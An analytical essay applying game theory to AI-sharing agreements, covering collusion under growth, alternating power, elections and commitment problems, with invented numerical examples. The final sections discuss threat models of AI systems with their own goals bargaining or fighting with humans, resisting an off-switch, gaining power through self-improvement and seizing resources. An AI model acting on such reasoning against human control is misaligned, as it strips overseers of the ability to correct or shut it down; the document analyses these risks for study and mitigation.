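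Suspending the agreement in good years and resuming it in lean ones would make it harder to sustain, because an agreement that covers only lean years is worth less and each party has less to lose by breaking it. In the example with 150 and 50, each party would get 45 in good years and 25 in lean ones, only 5 a year more on average than its fallback, and the threshold would rise to 0.83. The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), reached the same conclusion about firms. Those that can choose only between full collusion and full competition collude at fewer levels of demand than those that can adjust their prices.

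The 1986 paper draws its historical evidence from American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the cement industry. The railroads and car makers fought price wars when demand was high. Cement was a harder case for the theory because economists had cited it as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions, but Rotemberg and Saloner found that cement prices tended to fall when demand rose. These cases are consistent with the mechanism, but they come from pricing, where a breach is reversible and firms can adjust terms by small amounts.

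The model assumes that each period's demand is independent of the last. Haltiwanger and Harrington dropped that assumption in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, so that firms could see a recession or a recovery coming. The gain from cheating was still greatest in booms, but firms found it hardest to collude in recessions, when they had little future profit to lose in a price war.

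The same reasoning applies to a stagnating AI system. Suppose it yields 100 this year, and both parties know it will yield 50 a year from now on. A party that breaks the equal split gains 50 now but loses 10 a year from next year, a loss worth 40 today at δ = 0.8, so the agreement fails. If the yield were about to rise to 150 for good, breaking the split would still gain 50 but the loss would be worth 120, and the agreement would hold. The outcome depends on how future yields compare with today's. News that progress has stalled could therefore end an agreement that had survived years of rapid growth, if the parties' η is low.

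That conclusion depends on the fallback growing no faster than the agreement's value. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* found that Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction can reverse when firms have little capacity. When capacity is tight and demand is high, even a price war is fairly profitable, so the threat of one deters firms less as demand grows. In the example with growth to 150, suppose each side could make 65 a year alone instead of 45. Each would then lose only 10 a year by breaking the agreement, and the agreement would fail despite the growth. When computing power is scarce and each party has its own supply, each may well gain nearly as much alone as under the agreement.

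Fast growth also tends to come with high returns on investment, which make the agreement harder to sustain. *Cyclical Markups*, which compared theories of why profit margins rise and fall, noted that colluding firms worry less about future punishment when rates of return go up. A company that can earn 50% a year on whatever it seizes has a β of 1/1.5, or 0.67, however patient its directors are. If the value of the agreement grows by 20% a year, the company's effective discount factor is 0.80 and it stays in. It leaves if that growth stops while returns elsewhere remain high, because the factor falls back to 0.67.

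### Waiting for a larger sum

Growth affects when the parties sign an agreement as well as whether they keep it. In Rubinstein's model the pie never changes size, so players who know everything about each other agree at once. In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, Merlo and Wilson (1995) let both the size of the pie and the order of moves change at random from round to round. Players may then delay agreement, and the delay can benefit all of them.

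Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, gives a simple version with two sizes. Suppose that A and B are dividing a single sum of 100, and that each year there is a 30% chance that it will grow to 300 and stay there. They get nothing until they agree, and δ is 0.8. Let W be the value of waiting for the larger sum:

W = 0.8 × (0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × W), so W = 72 / 0.44 = 164.

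Any division of 100 leaves at least one party with less than it could expect from waiting, so the parties wait. A single owner of the whole sum would also wait. If the larger sum were 150, W would be only 82 and the parties would settle immediately.

Merlo and Wilson (1997), in *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining*, proved that when players share a discount factor and are dividing something like money, there is a single stationary equilibrium payoff (one where strategies depend only on the current situation), and it is efficient. A long negotiation over AI therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone is bargaining badly. Under other assumptions, however, delay can be wasteful. Ortner shows that when both parties are too optimistic about their bargaining power, they can delay even when they should settle, although the waste disappears if they can make offers quickly enough.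 Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, describes a model by Furusawa and Wen in which the fallback varies instead of the amount being divided, and there the delay is wasteful.

There are two further reasons to doubt that waiting is harmless with AI. First, something may go wrong in the meantime. If each year without an agreement carried a one-in-four chance of a disaster that left nothing to divide, and an agreement would prevent it, the value of waiting in the example would fall from 164 to 93, and the parties should settle for the 100. Second, the bargaining model assumes a single division, which fits a sale of an AI model's weights or a permanent licence. Parties who share a yearly income do not give up next year's growth by signing today, so they have no similar reason to wait.

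*Repeated bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2017) models two players who divide a new sum every period, with the proposer chosen at random. While they disagree over one sum, all the new ones are lost. In the only stationary equilibrium, they always agree immediately. The proposer takes the whole of any sum that is no more than half the average, and the players share larger sums. With sums of 150 and 50 and a discount factor δ of 0.8, the proposer takes all of the 50 and about 106 of the 150.

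Those terms assume that nobody can seize what the other has received, but in the running example the responder can. In a lean year it would accept nothing, because seizing the 50 would cost it 80 in future income. In a good year it would have 44 and could gain 106 by breaking the agreement, so it would break it. Bargaining power again leads to terms that the agreement cannot sustain, but this time only in good years.

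### What researchers have measured

Applying the formula to a real agreement requires a value for g. Researchers publish several growth rates for AI, but most of them don't measure growth in the value that the parties divide.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165 days on an older set of tasks. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human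 times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring here because the discount factor depends on the growth rate, not the level.

A model that can handle tasks ten times as long does not necessarily produce ten times as much value. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers and that usefulness in messy, real work is growing much more slowly. Naam relies partly on data from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress, but it is hard to convert into a growth rate for anything two parties could share.

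Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing power. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The kind of work matters too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the capacity to run AI agents with raw computing power, which grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. The difference comes from memory and from the speed of the connections between chips, which agents need more of. (Computing power can also keep growing while developers pause training, which matters for how quickly a party could break a pause.)

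Revenue is the closest of these measures to the quantity the models use. The newsletter Exponential View put the AI industry's annualised revenue at $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Revenue is still an imperfect measure, because parties divide what is left after costs, and capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now exceeds the cash from their operations. Revenue also leaves out much of what a government wants from control over AI, such as military advantage or protection from disasters.

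The last column of the table shows how long a breach could go unanswered without breaking the equal split if the value being shared grew at each of these rates for ever. The figures are for a party with β = 0.8 and η = 2.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on METR's tasks | about 10× | 4 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 6 months |
| AI revenue | 4.2× | 6 months |
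| Total computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Raw computing power, same year as agent capacity | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |

An agreement that relied on yearly checks would fail at every one of these rates. With η = 0, it would hold at all of them, even for a party with a β of only 0.3, so choosing the wrong row matters much less than being wrong about η.

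How long the growth lasts also matters, since none of these rates can continue for ever. Suppose the value grows 4.2-fold over the next year and then stops. The party with η = 2 would gain 30 units of utility by breaking the equal split and lose about 38 in present value, so the agreement holds even with yearly checks. If the fast growth lasts two years instead, the loss is only about 15 and the agreement breaks. The same agreement would hold if the parties signed it a year later, when only one year of fast growth remained.

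There are signs that some of the measures will grow more slowly. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth in the capacity to run agents, partly because Nvidia's next generation of chips will bring an improvement of about 2.2-fold per chip, down from eightfold. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, and that the share of firms paying for its services has barely risen since July. But its existing customers are spending far more than before.

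Capability growth has been speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a fast year makes another fast year more likely. Growth would then be closer to the example in which chance sets one permanent rate than to the one in which it sets a new rate every year. For parties with η = 2, uncertainty about a permanent rate is the more dangerous kind.

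The parties may not learn the rate at the same time, either. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report on the ground that it could help competitors, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. A developer in that position could know that an agreement was about to stop being worthwhile while its overseer still thought it safe. (Terms for parties whose forecasts conflict come later.)

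### Whether the parties can have enough

Nobody has measured η for a government or an AI developer, but their aims and behaviour give some indication of it. A company whose owners hold many other assets has little reason to value its second hundred billion dollars less than its first, so its η should be close to 0. Investment figures offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. According to Understanding AI, five large technology companies spent the equivalent of 2.3% of US GDP on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026. If extra income became much less valuable to them as they grew richer, they would have less reason to raise outside money to invest, but fear of being left behind could also explain the spending.

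A party that fears being left behind may care about its share, not the amount. For a state that wants half of the world's AI capability, half of a larger total is no better. Growth then cancels out of the calculation, so the effective discount factor is β. With payoffs proportional to shares, the threshold stays at 0.714.

Other parties may have wants that they can satisfy completely. The prospect of plenty can undermine an agreement with such a party before the plenty arrives, even though growth might seem to make agreement easy by soon providing enough for everyone. Suppose that A wants 120 a year and has no use for more, and that the total doubles every year from 100. In two years the total will be 400, and A's fallback of 30% will give it the full 120. If A breaks the equal split now, it gains 50 this year, loses at most 40 next year and loses nothing after that. It therefore breaks the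 agreement however patient it is. If the total stayed at 100, A would keep the agreement at any discount factor above 0.714.

Unequal terms can solve this when only one party is easily satisfied. Suppose B has η = 0 and both have β = 0.8. A takes 70 this year and 120 in each later year, while B takes the rest: 30 this year, 80 next year, 280 the year after, and more each year from then on. If A broke the agreement, it would gain only 30 now, and next year it would get its fallback of 60 instead of 120. That loss of 60 is worth 48 today, so A stays. B would gain 70 now but lose 20 next year and 160 the year after. Those two losses are worth 118 today, and larger ones follow, so B stays too.

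These terms depend on the growth happening. If the total stayed at 100 and A kept taking 70, B would get 30 a year, no more than its fallback, and would break the agreement.

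## Judging a deal when control passes back and forth

In the running example, A and B have the same powers every year. In many bargains over AI, though, only one side holds power at a time. An administration sets the rules for developers until another replaces it, and a developer with the best model can dictate terms until a rival overtakes it. The side in power could take everything, but it may leave something for the other side if it expects the same treatment after losing power.

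*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models two parties that share a fixed pie in every period. The party in power decides the division. Power follows a Markov process, in which the chances for the next period depend only on who holds power now and how strong that party is. A division is self-enforcing if the party in power never gains by taking everything.

### How secure the holder can be

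Suppose an AI system yields 100 a year and each side values a share x at √x (η = 0.5 in the previous section's terms). (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) A share of 100 is then worth 10, and a share of 50 is worth 7.07. If the two sides hold power equally often and whichever is in power takes everything, each gets an average value of 5 a year, less than the 7.07 it would get from an equal split.

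Let ρ be the chance that the holder keeps power until the next year, and let δ be 0.8. The parties use a grim trigger, which means that if a holder ever takes more than its agreed share, compromise ends and whoever is in power takes everything from then on.

Write P for the value of being in power once compromise has ended, and N for the value of being out of power:

P = 10 + 0.8[ρP + (1 − ρ)N]

N = 0.8[ρN + (1 − ρ)P]

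Adding the two equations gives P + N = 50. Subtracting the second from the first gives P − N = 10 / (1.8 − 1.6ρ). Half the sum of these two results is

P = 25 + 5 / (1.8 − 1.6ρ).

A holder that breaks the agreement gets P. An equal split for ever is worth 7.07 / 0.2 = 35.36, so the holder keeps the agreement if

35.36 ≥ 25 + 5 / (1.8 − 1.6ρ), which means **ρ ≤ 0.823.**

The equal split therefore holds only if the side in power has at most an 82% chance of keeping it from one year to the next. At that limit, a spell in power lasts between five and six years on average.

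| Chance of keeping power | Average spell in power | Smallest fixed share a holder accepts | δ needed for an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 36 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 3.3 years | 42 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 5 years | 48 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 10 years | 60 | 0.88 |

At 50%, any fixed split from 36–64 to 64–36 holds. At 90%, each side would insist on at least 60 when its turn came, so no fixed split would satisfy both.

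*Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) proves the general result for a model in which any number of groups produce output and the group in power divides it. If the groups are patient enough, at least one efficient division that keeps everyone's work and consumption the same whoever is in power will last. The less likely the group in power is to keep it, the more of these divisions last and the less patience they require.

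Two groups with a simple form of utility eventually reach such a division if one exists. Suppose ρ is 50% and A, which is in power, starts with an 80–20 split in its favour. That split lasts until B comes to power. B then needs 36, so the split moves to 64–36 and stays there through every later change of power.

### Why turnover helps here

This result differs from the earlier example of the insecure minister, whose risk of losing office weakened the agreement, because the minister left for good and nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. A political party that loses an election, or a developer that loses its lead, is still there and still wants a share. Its rival can then reward it for having shown restraint, or take everything if it showed none.

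With a fixed split, a party that loses power still receives its full share as long as both sides keep the agreement. If it loses power after breaking the agreement, it receives nothing until it regains power. A higher ρ therefore makes breaking the agreement more attractive and leaves the value of keeping it unchanged. In the running example, a party with an impatience factor of 0.8 that cares only about its time in office needs at least an 89% chance of keeping its role each year for the agreement to hold. With a fixed split, the holder's chance must be no more than 82%. Which figure applies depends on whether the decision-maker will still care about its share once it is out of power.

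Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their result with a view they trace to the economist Mancur Olson. According to the lecture notes *Political Compromise* (Acemoglu 2022), Olson argued that bandits who come and go will rob people of everything, while a bandit who stays has a reason to take only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. Acemoglu objects that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu and Mugabe seem to have been among the most kleptocratic. The notes also discuss research on eastern Congo, where a rise in the price of coltan, a mineral that is hard to hide and so easy to tax, gave armed groups more reason to seize places rich in it. Acemoglu points out that these groups may simply want more to loot. None of this evidence directly tests the model's prediction about turnover.

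In a numerical example by Acemoglu and colleagues, both groups prefer frequent turnover before they know who will hold power first. Once in power, a group with a small share gains from persistence, because the other side must offer it more to stop it breaking the agreement. If its share is large, it can lose from persistence, because its successor will be equally secure and will demand more. For example, if A is in power and takes 80 until B's first turn, its position is worth 41.6 when ρ is 50% and 40.5 when ρ is 90%. Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues see no strong reason to expect societies to move toward more frequent turnover by themselves.

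### When shares move with power

If no fixed split holds, the parties can still agree that whoever is in power takes the larger share. At ρ = 90%, a rule that gives 73 to the side in power and 27 to the other is self-enforcing. Each side then averages 6.87 a year, about 90% of the way from the 5 it would get without any compromise to the 7.07 it would get from an equal split. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, too, consumption and work keep fluctuating as power changes hands when discount factors are too low for any efficient division to last. The groups out of power also produce less than would be efficient, because a smaller total is less tempting to seize. The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model hold back in booms for much the same reason.

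A holder's strength can also vary while it is in power. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of Dixit, Grossman and Gul's work, finds that the holder's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last came to power. Two holders who are equally strong now can therefore be entitled to different shares.

Suppose, for example, that a weak holder has a 20% chance of losing power by the next year and a 40% chance of becoming strong. A strong holder cannot lose power directly, but has a 20% chance of becoming weak. Every new holder starts out weak, and δ is still 0.8. In the long run, the best self-enforcing deal gives a new holder 55. If the holder becomes strong, its share rises to 90 and stays there, even if it weakens again, until the other side comes to power.

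The strong holder settles for 90 because it will keep that share for a while after it weakens. If its share instead fell immediately to the lowest level a weak holder would accept, the agreement would offer it nothing in later years that it could not get by breaking the agreement, so it would demand the whole 100 while it was strong. Because each extra unit is worth less than the last, it takes less to reward a party with a good share for many years than with everything for a few.

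A government or developer that takes more than its present position seems to justify may still be honouring the compromise, by collecting what it was promised when it was stronger. If the other side mistakes this for a breach and retaliates, it ends an agreement that was working.

### How a supermajority rule can backfire

*The dynamics of political compromise* finds that supermajority rules can lead to less compromise, even though letting the holder impose a division only if it has a large majority is an obvious way to protect the weaker side.

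Suppose a fair coin flip decides each year which side has a majority. Under simple majority rule, if the majority side breaks an equal split, it gets 10 now and an average of 5 a year afterwards, worth 30 in total at a discount factor of δ = 0.8. Keeping the agreement is worth 35.4, so the agreement holds.

Suppose that a party needs a supermajority to impose a division, that each side has a supermajority in one year out of ten, and that each gets 50 by default in the other years. A party that uses its supermajority to take everything gets 10 now. It averages 6.66 in later years, because the default of 50 applies in eight years out of ten. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 36.6, and the equal split fails.

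The rule raises the yearly average for parties that never compromise from 5 to 6.66. But it also weakens the punishment for a breach, so in this example an agreement worth 7.07 a year no longer holds. Co-owners of an AI system who are considering a two-thirds voting rule would need to compare how much it limits a seizure with how much it protects a party that has already attempted one.

### What elections change

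The examples so far let power change hands in any year. An elected government usually knows that it has several years before the next vote, which makes an equal split much harder to sustain. With a four-year term, a new holder could take everything for four years before the other side could respond. A yearly δ of 0.8 becomes 0.8⁴, or 0.41, per term, so the new holder would break the equal split even if it were certain to lose the next election. If its chance of re-election were 50%, the split would need a yearly δ of at least 0.875. The length of the term can therefore matter more than the odds of re-election in judging a bargain with an administration.

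Voters can make an agreement more secure by basing their choice on how the holder behaves. Acemoglu's notes describe two parties whose preferred policies lie on opposite sides of the one that would beat any other in a vote. Suppose A's ideal is 2 units from this middle policy and B's is 1 unit away on the other side. Each party's yearly loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal. In yearly elections, voters keep electing A as long as it follows the middle policy, and switch to B for good if it does not. A loses 4 a year by following the middle policy. If it chooses its own ideal instead, it loses nothing this year but 9 in every later year, when B chooses B's ideal. A therefore follows the middle policy if δ is at least 4/9, or 0.44. If B's ideal were 1.5 units from the middle, a δ of 0.33 would be enough, because A would lose more under B.

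An approaching election can also delay an agreement that both sides would otherwise sign. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* (Ortner, 2013) models two parties that bargain over a single policy while their relative power shifts at random. The stronger party makes the offers. Without an election, they always agree immediately even though power shifts, because the stronger party offers the weaker one exactly what it could expect by waiting.

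When the policy also affects who wins a coming election, the parties may wait even though an immediate agreement would be efficient, because they cannot separate the policy's value from its effect on the election. Suppose every 10 units A takes for itself before the vote lower its chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and winning is worth 600 to A. Taking 10 units then lowers A's expected gain from the election by 12. A would rather take nothing now and claim its share after the vote, and it has no reason to give everything to B in the meantime.

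Ortner finds that this kind of gridlock arises only when the election is soon enough. When voters punish extreme policies, gridlock is certain if the parties value winning highly enough, and it is more likely when they are evenly matched. When the parties are instead dividing public spending, and whoever gets more of it gains support, they agree immediately, and the coming election makes the division more equal. A negotiation over AI rules that stalls shortly before an election may therefore resume afterwards, even if the parties want the same things from AI as before.

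### When the case applies to AI

The analysis applies only if the side in control can lose it. At ρ = 99%, the best symmetric deal has the holder give up 0.6 of the 100, and at 100% it gives up nothing. A short record is weak evidence of where ρ lies. A developer would stay ahead for five straight years 17% of the time if its yearly chance of keeping the lead were 70%, and 59% of the time if it were 90%. An equal split would hold at 70% and fail at 90%, so five years of unbroken leadership cannot settle whether it would hold.

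The party in control must also be unable to use that control to make its hold permanent. Acemoglu and colleagues assume this in their model, where the process that shifts power is taken as given. Acemoglu warns in the lecture notes that where rulers can entrench themselves, living longer or having more foresight does not improve their behaviour. In the model in *A Theory of Political Entrenchment* (Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2014), a left-wing party may choose policies that make its own lower-class voters poorer in order to stay in power, because poorer voters gain more from redistribution, which only that party can credibly promise.

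Even a little entrenchment can be enough to end a compromise. Suppose that ρ is 70% for both sides, so the equal split is safe. Then suppose that A, if it seized the AI system, could use it to raise its own chance of keeping power, while B's chance stayed at 70%. If A could reach 78%, it would break the agreement. An AI system could plausibly have this effect, for instance by helping a government to monitor its opponents or a developer to speed up its own research, as METR found at Anthropic. If the leader's models improve its research faster than its rivals' models improve theirs, past changes of leadership will make the lead look easier to lose than it is. (A lead that keeps growing needs a different test.)

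The parties must also gain from sharing, which they do in these examples because each extra unit is worth less than the last. To a company with η close to 0, taking 100 half of the time is as good as taking 50 every year, so an equal split would never hold unless a breach destroyed value. If power is equally likely to go to either side each year and δ is 0.8, a breach would have to reduce the yearly total from 100 to 75 or less. If the holder has a 90% chance of keeping power each year, the total would have to fall to about 52. Taking turns is therefore a weaker basis for compromise between two profit-seeking developers than between two governments that each badly want to avoid being shut out.

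## Judging a deal when one side keeps gaining power

A side that is out of power but expects another turn has a reason to wait. If its rival only gets stronger, waiting makes its position worse, and it may prefer to fight while it can still win. A state may see a rival that is close to building far more capable AI in this way, and so may a government that is losing its hold over a developer. (The figures in the examples are again invented, except where they come from a named paper.)

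### Why the rising side's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states still fail to agree on one. One answer is a commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to terms it will want to change once it is stronger. A rising state can sincerely promise generous terms for ever, but nothing stops it from offering less once it is stronger and its rival has to accept. The rival can foresee this and may attack first.

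This can happen even if neither side has misjudged the other and the declining side doesn't expect to be attacked later. According to Fearon, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept".

Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders believed that Russia's military power was growing dangerously. Russia's policy in the Balkans threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, and Russia might have wished to promise that it would not press its advantage there. But Austria would have had to put up with a somewhat more aggressive Russia once Russia was stronger, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

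### A test for peace

Suppose that A and B share an AI system, and that either can start a conflict whose winner keeps the system for good. The conflict permanently destroys a share c of the system's income. B's chance of winning is p₁ this year and falls to p₂ from next year on. The test below assumes that A, the rising side, sets the later terms, as in Fearon, and that the damage is a lasting share of the income, as in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

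Count the whole yearly yield as 1. If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − c)p₁ / (1 − δ).

If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole yield this year. From next year A will offer only as much as B could then expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − c)p₂ / (1 − δ).

B keeps the peace only if the second value is at least as large as the first. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives

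**(1 − c)(p₁ − δp₂) ≤ 1 − δ.**

Suppose the yield is 100 a year, δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and B's chance of winning now is p₁ = 0.7. Fighting now is worth 560 to B. If B's chance of winning will drop to p₂ = 0.6, peace is worth at most 100 + 0.9 × 480 = 532, so B fights. The deal breaks whenever p₂ is below about 0.64, so a drop of just over six percentage points is enough.

A decline can break the deal even if it is not certain. Suppose B's chance will probably stay at 0.7 but might drop to 0.3. B then cares about the average, which is 0.64 if the risk of the drop is 15%. A risk much above that breaks the deal. If the same risk returns every year until the drop happens, the limit is still about 15%, but B needs more than its usual share until then. At a yearly risk of 10%, B would need about 85 of the 100 each year, compared with 56 if there were no risk.

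Heavy discounting makes this kind of deal steadier, so longer horizons can undermine it, as they can with permanent seizure. At δ = 0.5, B tolerates even a guaranteed drop to 0.3, because peace is worth up to 124 and fighting only 112. For that drop, the deal holds at any δ up to 0.58.

Growth affects the deal in the same direction as patience. If B's discount factor before growth is 0.5 and the yield grows by 20% a year, B's effective discount factor is 0.6 (taking η as 0) and the deal breaks. Later control of the system is then worth too much compared with anything A can offer today.

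### What would rescue the deal

In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes the later offers, so it has to give the rising side only what that side could get by fighting, and it keeps everything that peace saves. B can therefore accept a much larger decline. The table gives the lowest later chance of winning at which B keeps the peace, with p₁ = 0.7 and c = 0.2 as before.

| δ | If A sets the later terms | If B sets the later terms |
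|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | any |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Below the figures in the last column, no way of bargaining can prevent the conflict. Powell's general rule is that a deal breaks if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting increases by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now. At δ = 0.9 and with a drop to 0.3, A could secure 240 by fighting now and 560 a year later, which is worth 504 today. That increase of 264 exceeds the surplus of 200.

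A right to propose the terms, or a veto over changes to them, could therefore preserve a deal when the declining side's later chance is between 0.39 and 0.64. But the rising side must be unable to override that right or veto once it is stronger, which is the same problem the deal has without them.

Slowing the shift in power can also make the deal hold. At δ = 0.9, it holds if B's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in equal steps over seven years, but not over six. Even over seven years, the split must be lopsided, with B receiving 97 of the 100 in the first year and 24 a year once its decline is complete.

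A could also pay in advance. To make up for a sudden drop to 0.3, it would have to give B about 244 on top of the whole first year's yield. A would willingly do this if it had the money, since it would still end up 200 better off than by fighting. Promising B the 244 from later income would not work, because A could break the promise. This may be why Fearon considers concessions of strength instead of money. A rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as a way of doing this, since states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too.

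### Restraint between rival states

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a United States that may acquire powerful AI well before other countries. Its rivals might fear that the United States would threaten their survival, and might take extreme action to prevent this, even at some risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such dominance possible, but rivals could act on the fear alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence.

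Patell and Guest examine a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. They see two obstacles. The first is the "power shift problem", in which the penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh what the United States could gain once it is dominant. Damage to a country's reputation may deter it today, but may matter little once the country no longer needs partners. The second is the "type shift problem", in which intentions change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want more as more comes within reach. A rival could therefore believe that today's leaders are sincere and still expect the promise to fail.

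The test above doesn't cover the second obstacle, which is that a government's aims can change. In Fearon's model, the deal fails even though the states have fixed aims and understand each other perfectly. If aims can also change, knowing a government's true intentions is less useful, because they may not last until it has to keep its promise.

Patell and Guest's most useful observation is that uncertainty makes restraint easier. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it. If the rival thinks each of these three claims is 60% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is about 22%, above the test's limit of 15%. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 40%, the total falls to about 14%, and the rival no longer gains by attacking. A modest amount of reassurance can therefore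 be enough, but if the rival were certain of the first two claims, the same reassurance would leave a 40% risk.

Patell and Guest distinguish signals that work by imposing costs, such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action very difficult or impossible. In terms of the test, a guarantee is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on what the rising side will later want. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Such a rule would help only if rivals believed that nobody could quietly remove it. (How a rival might check is a question for later.)

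### When the rising side is an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to AI systems that have their own goals, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. Goldstein leaves out much stronger systems, arguing that bargaining models do not apply when one side can win while losing almost nothing.

Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift for several reasons. More data and computing power make models more capable. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and sudden shifts are harder to bargain over than gradual ones. AI systems may also improve their successors, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they have begun to. These gains don't translate directly into a better chance of winning a conflict, since humans would also have AI systems on their side. But under the test, the shift doesn't have to be large to break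 a deal if the parties are patient.

Some bargains would also shift power by themselves. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, and Fearon notes that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Goldstein points to two similar disputes between humans and AI systems. An AI becomes stronger in the next round of bargaining if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker in every later round if it accepts an off-switch.

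These disputes need not end in conflict if the parties can make small enough concessions. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which control of territory affects each side's chance of winning a war. As long as each concession changes that chance only slightly, the stronger side makes a series of demands, and the weaker side expects to do as well by accepting each one as by fighting. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20% of the income and the parties are very patient, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to ensure a war. Powell thinks jumps that large are implausible for mountain passes and rivers. Because an off-switch either works or doesn't, it is easier to imagine control of one causing such a jump.

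Even when power shifts without a jump, the weaker side loses control, because it avoids war by giving up a little at a time. The absence of open conflict is therefore poor evidence that humans are keeping their share of control.

Goldstein adds two other dangers. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win a conflict. They may also lack the limits, such as sparing each other's cities, that help human enemies contain a war. Goldstein suggests measuring capabilities better, capping their growth, ruling out self-improvement, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. Capping growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, because the test is easy to pass if p₂ stays close to p₁.

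### Peace can still leave humans worse off

Goldstein compares peace with war, while Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares it with life before AI. Mohseni argues against the common hope that humans and AI systems will go on needing each other and so both do well, since bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal. An AI that could seize land and energy, or outbid humans for them, can leave humans with less without a deal than they had before AI existed. Humans might then rightly sign a peaceful and efficient agreement and still be worse off than if AI had never been built.

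In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI makes humans more productive, so they need only a share x_h of the resources to live as well as before. In one computed case their productivity triples and x_h is one third. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. When an AI with capability κ keeps everything for itself and works alone, it produces κθ. When it works with humans and leaves them a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If it doesn't care about humans, it prefers to work with them only if

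κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

Humans need x to be greater than x_h. Leaving aside a minimum share that the AI must pay to keep people working, both sides can do better together than apart only if

**x_h < 1 − θ.**

Suppose x_h is one third. An AI that could produce 60% as much alone as with human help would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep that help. This is more than x_h, so good terms exist. An AI that could produce 70% as much alone would give up only 30%, which is less than x_h. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a very capable AI that still depends on humans can be a good partner when a weaker one that no longer needs them cannot.

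A second kind of leverage is the damage that humans could do to the AI if talks failed. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and human help. The AI will then accept terms that leave humans better off than before AI only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

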